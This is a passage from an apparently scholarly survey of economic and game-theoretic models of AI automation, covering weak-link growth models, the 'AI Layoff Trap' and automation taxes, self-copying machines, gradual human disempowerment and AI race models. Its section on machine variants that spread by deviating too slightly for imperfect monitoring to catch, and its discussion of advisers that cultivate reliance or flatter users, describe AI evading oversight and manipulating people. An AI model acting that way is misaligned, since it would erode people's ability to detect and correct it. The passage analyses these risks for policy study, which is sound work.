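|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The results for cognitive labour depend heavily on σ, and at σ = 1 the gain would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. They cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour that mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that σ must be lower because those estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. They also note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income paid to information technology fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, that share should have grown. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI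 Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of a later essay by Jones, reports a gain of 19 per cent from replacing half of all inputs, which matches the formula with σ at 0.2.

Weak links also exist within a single job. In the talk slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much besides read scans. Automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise its wage. Uber drivers do little besides drive, so Jones expects full automation to lower their pay. A rising wage is poor evidence that a job is safe, because it can keep rising until shortly before machines take over the last task.

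### Why weak links delay full automation without preventing it

The calculation for software holds the set of automated tasks fixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, lets that set grow. As Jones and Tonetti describe the model, bottlenecks may restrain growth for as long as some tasks need people, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Automation need not reduce labour's share of income before then. Each newly automated task moves income from labour to capital, but as machines produce more, the price of their output falls, which moves income back to labour. If the two effects cancel, labour's share of income can stay constant while people do a smaller and smaller share of tasks.

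In Jones and Tonetti's model, the pace of automation depends on research. Better ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. To set that pace, they used an OpenAI research tool to list the tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did about 33 per cent of tasks in the private economy in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

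Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the rate seen across the private economy since 1950. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Past data cannot show whether the last few human tasks will ever be automated, so they try three assumptions about those tasks.

| Tasks left to people in the long run | Labour's share of income | Growth, slow version | Growth, fast version |
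|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for ever | Rises to 100% | Falls towards 0.5% a year | Falls towards 0.5% a year |
| Ever fewer, but never none | Stays near 64% | Climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Explodes before 2060 |
| None after some date | Falls to zero | Explodes, more than 75 years from now | Explodes before 2060 |

In the slow version, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. Growth reaches only about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth. During those decades, the economy would look much the same whether people were going to keep a lasting role or lose it. In the fast version, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Jones's slides from May 2026 include a slightly faster version, in which growth reaches 13 per cent.

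The middle row of the table looks most like lasting partial automation, but it is fragile. Growth is steady only if a measure of how strongly ideas and output feed each other stays below 1. Jones and Tonetti put this measure at 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. Their approximate formula for the slow version is (0.5 + 1.7/(1 − σ))/3. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, which is within the range of estimates for capital and labour, raises the measure from just under 1 to 1.3, and growth explodes.

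Weak links do not keep the last tasks human, because growth makes human work more expensive and so increases the incentive to automate it. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, by contrast, automation makes labour cheaper in the next task that machines might take, which reduces the incentive to automate further. The outcome in the table's first row lasts only because Jones and Tonetti assume that machines can never do the last 3 per cent of tasks. They conclude that the feedback between automation and ideas eventually outweighs the weak links unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

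A society could impose such a limit by law, but weak links would make it expensive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses in the United States had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at their historical rate on the tasks they already did. With σ at 0.1, the loss is still 57 per cent. These figures depend on the tool's estimates of past automation. If tasks were actually automated at half the estimated rate, the minimum amount by which machines improved faster than people each year falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the case that automation drove most growth largely disappears.

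### Whether human tasks have a limit

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by the computation a machine needs to perform them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially. Some tasks will always be beyond machines if the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, but if it has one, machines reach it at a definite date.

With no limit on automation, wages depend on how fast it proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down, while new machines make the remaining human work scarcer, which pushes wages up. In the paper's illustration, σ is 0.5 and the economy can sustain capital growth of 18 per cent a year. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year, wages grow, and faster automation makes them grow faster. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but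 faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, labour stops being scarce and wages fall to the return on a machine. In the paper's "business-as-usual" scenario, the share shrinks by only 1 per cent a year, and output and wages each grow by about 2 per cent a year.

With a limit, wages collapse no matter how much people save. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete, and the economy goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a rapid burst of automation followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse in this case too, but start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up, so a fall in wages does not prove that full automation is near.

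Korinek and Suh note, when they introduce the bounded case, that human brains perform a finite amount of computation, so it is hard to believe that there is literally no limit. The unbounded case makes more sense as an approximation for a few decades, or as a description of work that people choose not to automate. They give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Workers gain from the restriction, but society gives up a growing fraction of its potential output, and the model does not explain why people would keep accepting that.

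A bottleneck helps workers only if it consists of human work. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, the limited supply slows investment but not automation. Wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though machines can never do every task.

Automation might also stop because machines lack the data to learn some tasks. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from data that production generates. If data from one task is useless for another, machines can get so much better at the tasks they already do that capital concentrates in those tasks and the economy stays partly automated permanently. If learning carries over between tasks, automation spreads from one to the next. General-purpose language models seem closer to the second case, because they learn many kinds of work from the same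 training.

### Disputes over how long the weak links last

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper for containing little that is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks at once, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. The model also does not separate AI research from other research, so AI cannot speed up its own improvement in particular. Its parameters come from decades of data, although AI may be changing how productive research is. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose number could grow through investment and relieve the shortage of human labour.

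The fast version partly answers the objection about past data, because it applies the record of the fastest-changing industry to the entire economy. Jones and Tonetti regard their two versions as extremes and think reality will probably fall between them. They also point out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even though electricity, engines and the internet each transformed work. Jones adds that self-driving cars have needed more than 20 years since the 2005 contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Neither point answers the objection about aimed research. Weak links raise the price of the remaining human work, which raises the reward for research on automating it, and the model leaves out how research would respond.

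In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects general-purpose robots to match people at ordinary labour by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Once robots match people, the bottlenecks would be things like energy, and a low σ would no longer protect workers. Jones and Tonetti expect that for several decades people will still care for confused patients at night, rewire old buildings, teach kindergarten and negotiate delicate deals. The 2030 forecast depends on extending to physical work a trend measured mainly on software: the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Robots must also overcome limits of hardware and cost. But unless something else kept people doing the tasks Jones and Tonetti list, a delay of ten or twenty years would only postpone their automation.

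All the stopping points in these models are equilibria in the automation share. At such a point, the work left to people could be nursing, wiring and teaching, while autonomous systems run the companies and choose the research. The models assume that firms take wages and rents as given, and they leave out the customers a firm loses when other firms dismiss their workers. They also leave out states' fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, and any rule enforcing an autonomy threshold.

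## Models of competing firms: automation beyond what they would jointly choose

A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps all the wages it saves. The people it dismisses then spend less, and most of that spending would have gone to other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model competing firms that all foresee this drop in spending and still automate more than is good for their own profits. Their model covers how much work is automated but not how autonomous the machines are.

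### What each firm chooses and what all would choose together

The firms are identical, and people do all their tasks at first. Four quantities determine what happens next:

- s is the saving per automated task, which is the wage minus the cost of having AI do the task.
- ℓ is the demand that the firms together lose for each worker they replace. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on these firms' products, and η is the fraction of a lost wage that new jobs or benefits replace.
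- N is the number of firms. They sell the same product at the same price, so each receives 1/N of customers' spending and bears 1/N of any fall in it.
- k is the integration cost, a measure of how hard it is to fit AI into a firm's work. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so if a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα.

Owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products, so the lost demand does not return that way.

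A firm gains from automating one more task as long as the saving s exceeds the integration cost kα plus the firm's share of the lost demand, ℓ/N, so it stops at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms jointly chose one level to maximise their total profit, they would count all of ℓ and stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k. A result below 0 means no automation, and a result above 1 means full automation.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per task, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30 per cent of lost wages, so ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With five firms and k = 1, each firm automates 63 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would maximise their joint profit. Compared with no automation, the joint optimum would raise each firm's profit by 0.061 for every task it has, while competition raises it by only 0.022. Workers' income falls to 56 per cent of its original level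 under competition, compared with 76 per cent at the joint optimum. Owners and workers are therefore both worse off than they would be at the joint optimum.

Foresight does not stop firms from over-automating, because 63 per cent automation is a dominant strategy. The other firms' choices lower a firm's revenue by an amount it cannot influence, so they do not affect its best level of automation. If the other four stay at 35 per cent and one firm moves to 63, it gains 0.039 per task while the others lose 0.078 between them. It would gain just as much if the others had already moved. The firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where a promise of restraint does not change any firm's best choice, although it could in an assurance game. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, the writer John Ganz (2026) compares the model to Marx's view that competition coerces firms into steps that make sense for each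 of them but undermine the system they all depend on.

More competition increases the excess. In the example, a monopolist would automate 35 per cent of tasks, since it would bear the whole loss of demand. Two firms would each automate 52.5 per cent, and with a very large number of firms the share would approach 70 per cent, twice the joint optimum.

### How integration costs hold automation below 100 per cent

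The 63 per cent in the example is a stable stopping point, because no firm gains by moving away from it. But it lasts only as long as integration stays difficult. The table shows the effect of lowering k while everything else in the example stays fixed.

| Integration cost k | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 42% | 23% |
| 1 | 63% | 35% |
| 0.63 | 100% | 56% |
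| 0.5 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.35 or less | 100% | 100% |

Competing firms automate everything once k falls to 0.63. Once k falls to 0.35, they would automate everything even if they could decide together, so they no longer have a shared interest in restraint. In general, that shared interest disappears when s reaches k + ℓ.

Better AI would probably lower k. A general agent that can learn a job from a company's documents and use its existing software takes less work to fit to the company than a program built for one task. A rise in AI autonomy, which the model does not represent, could therefore remove the point at which the automation share stops rising.

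Workers can also make integration harder. In April 2026 Meta began recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes as training data for its AI systems. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and by June the company had scaled it back. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model in which an AI system must learn a job from the person doing it, who can withhold what it needs. Firms that pay only wages may then automate more slowly than is efficient, the opposite of the Layoff Trap. A credible bonus for completing the training removes the slowdown, so it lasts only until firms offer one.

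The basic version of the Layoff Trap assumes fixed wages. If automation pushes wages down, workers become cheaper to keep, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.6, the share of tasks each firm automates would fall to 26 per cent, and the joint optimum would fall to 9 per cent. The two shares become equal only if wages fall so close to the cost of AI that automation is no longer profitable, which would leave workers little better off than if machines had replaced them.

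Whether full automation is ever the best joint outcome also depends on whose income counts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that when AI becomes good enough, even a planner who cares about workers would automate everything. This holds only if the saving per task can grow without limit, but in their basic model it cannot exceed the wage. If AI and its integration were both free in the example, automating a task would add 0.65 to profits and take 0.70 from workers' incomes, so a planner who gave the two equal weight would still automate nothing.

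### Why only a tax on automation closes the gap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies. The table applies their formulas to the example with k = 1.

| Remedy | Share each firm automates | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Sharing all profits with workers | 58% | 35% |
| Agreement among four of the five firms | 42% for members, 63% for the fifth | 35% |
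| Retraining that halves workers' lost income | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Tax of 0.28 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to customers' spending however much a firm automates, so it does not affect the firm's choice. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Profit-sharing restores some lost demand, but no firm would adopt it voluntarily, because each unit of profit that a firm in the example gave away would bring back only 0.1 in sales.

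An agreement among all five firms would reach the joint optimum if it held. But each firm would gain by breaking it, and rivals cannot easily see how much of its work a firm has automated. The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint in a repeated game, but automation is costly to reverse, so retaliation may come too late to matter.

Retraining narrows the gap by making automation less harmful. If workers recovered all their lost income, both shares would be 70 per cent. The firms would automate more than before, but no more than they would jointly choose.

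The tax works because it charges each firm for the damage it does to the others. An automated task destroys ℓ of demand, and the firm that automates it already bears ℓ/N, or 0.07. The tax adds the remaining ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.28. With k = 0.5, the same tax brings firms back from full automation to the joint optimum of 70 per cent. If AI also produces more per task than a person, the tax must be higher, because each firm then automates faster in the hope of taking customers from the others, and the gains cancel out when they all do so.

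Firms might still oppose the tax, because whether it benefits them depends on how the government uses the revenue. If the government returns it in equal lump sums, each firm earns the joint maximum. If the government keeps it, each firm in the example pays 0.098 per task it has and ends up 0.037 worse off than with no automation, whereas competing without the tax leaves it 0.022 better off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour spending the revenue on displaced workers, which would help firms only to the extent that it restored demand.

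The tax is also designed to correct a loss of demand, not to hold automation at a chosen level. To keep automation at 35 per cent if k fell from 1 to 0.5, a government would have to raise the tax from 0.28 to 0.455. With k at 0.1, any tax below 0.53 would allow full automation and any tax above 0.63 would stop automation completely. As integration becomes easier, a government must therefore set the tax more precisely to keep automation partial.

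Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the model assumes basic income will fail by defining it as a constant amount of spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that their result does not cover every design of basic income. Santens argues that a secure income could let people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, all of which would raise η. But a higher η would lead firms to automate more. Santens would welcome that, because he thinks the harm comes from tying income to jobs, and he wants robots to advance as fast as they safely can.

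### Whether the lost demand is really lost

Firms share an interest in restraint only if the spending they lose from dismissed workers is not made up elsewhere. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht attacks a popular scenario in which AI layoffs feed on themselves with "no natural brake". He argues that prices are the brake, because greater supply lowers them and people then buy more. He is criticising a scenario that *The AI Layoff Trap* cites, not its model, but prices matter in the model too. In the basic version, firms sell the same quantity whatever happens, so lost spending only lowers the price. Customers who keep their incomes gain from the lower price, but the calculation of the total loss omits that gain.

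Falling interest rates could also restore demand. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In an economy without frictions, interest rates fall until somebody else borrows and spends those savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a corrective tax would not be justified in such an economy. They defend the tax for cases where rates are too close to zero to fall far enough, or where displaced workers cannot borrow against future earnings.

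Other policies might work even in those cases. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find the same externality in a model of a whole economy, where automation can cause a slump if policy does not respond. A central bank that keeps everyone employed can turn the slump into a boom. It may have to accept higher inflation at first, and later it may be unable to cut interest rates far enough. Employment subsidies and cuts in labour taxes help by lowering firms' labour costs and supporting workers' spending. None of these policies slows automation, since firms in the model automate every task that technology allows. So a government that managed demand well could remove the firms' collective reason to automate less.

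There is little evidence that firms are already in the trap. Its distinctive sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the necessary scale. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI in about 55,000 of them.

### Excessive automation without competition

Firms might automate too much even without rivals. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models an economy with a single representative firm, which automates too much because displaced workers cannot borrow. These workers lose income at once and recover part of it slowly as they move to other occupations, so they would like to borrow against their later earnings. The firm weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate and ignores that its workers lose income when they need it most. A merger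 of all firms would end the Layoff Trap, but it would not solve this problem.

With the model fitted to the US economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, half of the transition takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent. These results support a slower transition but give no reason to stop automation at a lower level, because the best policy leaves automation untaxed in the long run.

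### Keeping a tax in force

A lasting limit would need a tax that officials could measure and maintain. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an AI system has no salary to charge payroll tax on, so an employer who replaces people with AI currently pays less tax. One alternative, taxing what firms pay to use another company's model, could encourage them to build their own, although few firms outside the AI industry could afford to. A tax per automated task would be the same for a narrow program as for a general agent doing the same work, so it would restrain the automation share without directly limiting autonomy.

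*The AI Layoff Trap* has a bigger gap in its treatment of competition between countries. It models one sector in a closed economy, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note only briefly that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. They suggest international coordination, or border charges like those in carbon policy, but do not model whether governments would agree to either.

The firms in the model also choose only once, and the model includes new kinds of work only through η. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little. In the basic version, every firm keeps 1/N of the customers however little it automates, so a cautious firm earns less but never closes. This would change if firms differed. A start-up with no existing staff to reorganise might have a k of 0.5, while its older rivals have a k of 1. The start-up would automate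 everything, its rivals would stop at 63 per cent, and it could use its lower costs to take their customers.

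## Evolutionary models: whether limited automation drifts

A limit on automation could erode without anyone deciding to abandon it. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* describes people losing control of their economy through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Evolutionary models suit this kind of change because they track which variants spread, regardless of what anyone intends. Theorists often apply them to races between AI developers, but selection could also act on the machines or on the habits of the people who use them.

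### Machines that make more machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines produce both consumption goods and new machines. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, and can unplug it. The software determines only how the machine's output is divided. A machine with software h puts its first h units of output into new machines and the rest into consumption goods. It installs a copy of its software on every machine it makes. Production uses machines up, so a machine with h = 1 exactly replaces itself.

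Suppose that a machine with e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and that 100 machines share 100 units of electricity. Each machine produces two units. With h = 1, these are one replacement machine and one consumption good, so people consume 100 goods, the most this economy can supply. If the software instead puts all output into machines, their number grows until 300 of them share the same electricity. Each then produces only the one unit needed to replace itself, so people have nothing to consume, even though total output has risen from 200 to 300.

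Ely and Szentes ask which outcomes are evolutionarily stable against machines whose software differs slightly, perhaps because of a copying error.

### Why prices contain the variants only under perfect transparency

In the example, a normal machine costs 1 to buy and 1 to power, and its output sells for 2. Suppose an error creates a variant with h = 1.1, which makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 consumption goods. If its copies sell at the normal price, its owner also earns 2 and has no reason to unplug it. The variant population grows by 10 per cent a round, while normal machines only replace themselves.

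If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, the price of machines with h above 1 can fall to zero. The variant's owner then earns only 0.9 from consumption goods, which does not cover the electricity, so the owner leaves the machine unplugged. Ely and Szentes's Theorem 1 uses such prices to show that the efficient outcome can be stable, but it does not show that a market will reach those prices. Even with full transparency, pricing every machine at 1 would also be an equilibrium, and variants would then spread.

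If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at one price and every variant with h above 1 spreads. The only stable outcome is the one without consumption, because no variant can make more than one machine where each machine has just enough electricity to make one.

Ely and Szentes consider the case in between the most realistic. Buyers see a noisy reading of how many machines the producer of a given machine made, equal to the true number plus an error between −a and a. Since a normal machine makes one, any reading up to 1 + a could come from a normal machine. Suppose buyers scrap every machine with a higher reading, which is the worst case for a variant. If G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x, the variant's numbers multiply each round by

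h × G(1 + a − h).

This equals 1 for a normal machine. As h rises, it changes at the rate

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h),

where g is the probability density of the error. The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from more frequent detection. Close to h = 1, the first term is nearly 1 and the second nearly 0, because buyers catch a tiny deviation only when the error is close to its maximum, which almost never happens. The gain is therefore proportional to the size of the deviation, while the loss grows roughly with its square or faster.

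The table shows the effect for a = 0.1, assuming that small errors are the most common and that the density falls in a straight line to zero at ±0.1.

| Extra machines made per round | Chance of detection | Change in the variant's numbers per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005% | +0.09% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | −8% |

Prices eliminate only the large deviations. More precise readings reduce the size of the deviations that can spread but don't eliminate them. According to Theorem 3, the only stable outcome under any imperfect monitoring of this kind is that people consume nothing.

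The theorem gives no timescale for this. In the example, the fastest-growing variant doubles its numbers about every 140 rounds. If readings were ten times as precise, doubling would take about 14,000 rounds, so better monitoring might make the drift too slow to matter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* describes the intensity of selection, or how quickly successful behaviour spreads, as crucial for predicting outcomes. It adds that theorists may have to adapt evolutionary concepts before applying them to artificial agents.

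### What the result depends on

The claim that any imperfection is fatal depends on how measurement errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density, which must fall to zero at the edge of its range. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch a variant with h = 1.01 in 5 per cent of cases instead of 0.5 per cent, and scrapping would eliminate variants of every size. Buyers in the model also treat any reading within the normal range as proof of normal software, because they never expect a copying error. Real buyers who knew that copying errors happen could pay less for software with suspicious readings, especially once variants became common.

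Variants also spread only because machines pass on their own software. AI companies normally install each copy of a model from a master file, so an error in one copy does not reach the next. Inheritance becomes more realistic when AI systems help train their successors, as they have begun to do, because a bias in one model could then carry over to the next.

Changes to AI systems may not be small and random either. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market (2026)*, language-model agents answer arithmetic problems for money. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it, using an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The process that alters the instructions might push them in one direction even without selection, so a control version copies agents at random. The experiment puts real language models under market selection, but the experimenters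 set the rule that successful agents are copied.

Finally, nobody in Ely and Szentes's economy acts for the public. An inspector could average the readings from 10,000 machines descended from the same ancestor, which in the example would cut the typical error from about 0.04 to 0.0004 and reveal an excess of 0.01. The model also assumes that the owners of electricity keep supplying all of it even when they earn nothing from it and consumption is zero. The proof shows that variants can invade the efficient outcome, but it does not trace a path from there to zero consumption.

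The model is therefore poor evidence that markets will starve people. But it shows that machines with almost no autonomy could divert an economy's resources if they controlled their own copying. A rule about autonomous action might not cover this case.

### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose influence even if AI systems did what their owners asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and cannot mistreat them too badly, since they might refuse to cooperate.

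Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. The dependence weakens as machines take over the work, and so does people's ability to steer society deliberately. A strike has little force if the employer can use AI instead. Consumers direct production only while they have money to spend, and most of them get it from wages, which account for about 60 per cent of US GDP. Cultures have had a similar safeguard, because communities that adopted very harmful beliefs tended to fail, and the beliefs disappeared with them. AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs whatever happened to the people who held them.

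The closest existing example is the *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without having to bargain with taxpayers. The comparison supports the mechanism, but the outcome is not inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution tries to correct another, the problem can move elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the government for their living just as it stops depending on them for revenue. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the proceeds on lobbying against limits on automation.

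Much of this argument concerns the automation share. Thousands of supervised, narrow programs could assess taxes, watch borders and process benefits, removing a government's need for most of its staff without any system crossing the autonomy threshold. Other parts concern autonomy, such as the prediction that firms with strict human oversight will lose to firms that let AI make decisions. A threshold could block some of that delegation, but it would not restore an institution's need for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it.

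Competition could have similar effects even where people stay involved. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will probably face competition from teams that combine people with AI assistants before they face it from autonomous agents. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people are nominally doing it.

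### Whether people would keep their influence

The strongest reply is that when people lose wages, the wealth does not go to machines. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to owners of capital, who are people. Competition gives those owners no reason to let an AI system keep its profits, since the system can work unsupervised and still earn money for them. The likely result is an extreme concentration of power, with a few people still in charge.

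This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but a much weaker defence of most people's influence. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still earn a wage, but someone living on dividends or a state income could not, and would rely entirely on a government that no longer needed their work.

The post also argues that the people at the top could agree to stop before they lost control themselves. A few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. The post then gives counterarguments, which it concedes are stronger than expected. There might be 20 leading companies and hundreds of officials to coordinate, customers might prefer advisers that flatter them, and countries might refuse the inspections needed to trust one another's systems. Its guess is still that everyone losing power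 while AI systems are aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

A slow decline would also give people time to understand it and respond, which they might not have in a sudden takeover. *How to Count AIs (2026)*, a work of legal scholarship, notes that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. But people would need the influence they are losing in order to respond, so they would have to act while governments and employers still needed them, which could be well before the harm was obvious.

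Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas people have historically fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. Countries also differ, and Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may help it cope with the shock. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects and that current protests are too small to halt AI. His objection makes a smooth worldwide decline less likely, but it does not show that resistance would hold automation at a stable level, and he himself expects reversals and sudden breaks.

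### Users who stop checking

Influence can also fall because individuals stop using their own judgement. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers users who can either check an AI system's answers or accept them unchecked. Checking takes time, and one person's checking makes almost no difference to the number of errors in the information everybody relies on. But if most people skip it, undetected errors build up in that information, and people gradually lose the ability to notice them.

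Hila represents this with four payoffs. A user gets T by delegating while others check, R if everyone checks, P if everyone delegates, and S by checking while others delegate. He assumes T > R > P > S, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone delegates and gets P instead of R.

He then describes three possible outcomes for society. In "delegation lock-in", even careful users give up checking because it puts them at a disadvantage. In the second, a lasting minority of careful users prevents this. In the third, institutions change the payoffs through audits, penalties and rules requiring people to disclose how they used AI.

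The paper proves little of this. The dilemma's bad outcome follows directly from the ordering Hila assumes, and he does not measure the time users save or the harm their errors cause. The equations that connect individual habits to collective results contain functions he leaves unspecified, so nobody could use them to calculate which outcome will occur or how many careful users would be enough.

Hila also mixes two different games, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. His formula for the benefit of delegating includes a term rn, which grows with the number n of people who delegate, and such a term could make the game an assurance game. In that case, a temporary campaign could move people permanently to the better outcome, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires lasting rewards or penalties.

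*The Reverse Big Push (2026)* derives the tipping point of such a game for firms that choose between automating work and using AI to augment their workers. Augmentation pays better once the share of firms choosing it exceeds a critical value. When shared business conditions fluctuate and are currently neutral, firms move towards augmentation if the critical share is below one half and towards automation if it is above. Neither outcome is permanent, because conditions eventually swing far enough in each direction to make either choice dominant. But the model assumes that conditions have no trend. If AI improved steadily relative to human oversight, the swings would increasingly favour automation.

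Checking AI's work may also get harder the longer people go without doing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* finds that an economy in which people supervise AI is unstable, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to judge the work. Experts speed this up because their corrections become training data for the AI that replaces them.

Even a system that can only give advice could gain influence this way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel (2026)* models a person who follows an AI adviser with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done without the advice. That probability rises with use and falls with disuse, so an adviser that encourages reliance now has more influence later. The model is deliberately crude and leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own.

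### What a limit on autonomy leaves unprotected

The systems in these examples could all stay below Aguirre's threshold, since the machine only divides its output, the program only assesses taxes and the chatbot only gives advice. People could still lose goods, political leverage or the ability to judge what they are told. Limiting AI autonomy therefore does not ensure that human influence stays stable, although none of this work shows that it must decline.

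Keeping limited automation stable would require separate safeguards, such as human control over how AI software is copied, secure claims to income, and enough trained people to check important work. These safeguards would need constant upkeep. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse (2026)* presents a model in which moderate dependence on AI is stable only while people actively correct its effects, for example by curating data. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. These figures could reveal that people were losing influence in a country where no system had ever crossed the threshold for full autonomy.

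## Models of rival states: when holding back is an equilibrium

A government that built such safeguards would still have to consider its rivals. If a rival crossed the autonomy threshold and gained a decisive lead, a careful country could lose its influence far faster than through gradual drift. Game theorists have studied this problem mainly for *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and mostly with the United States and China in mind. Their models therefore concern what AI systems can do rather than the automation share. In an influential early model, competition makes developers careless. Several later models treat the rivalry as an assurance game, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to.

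### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

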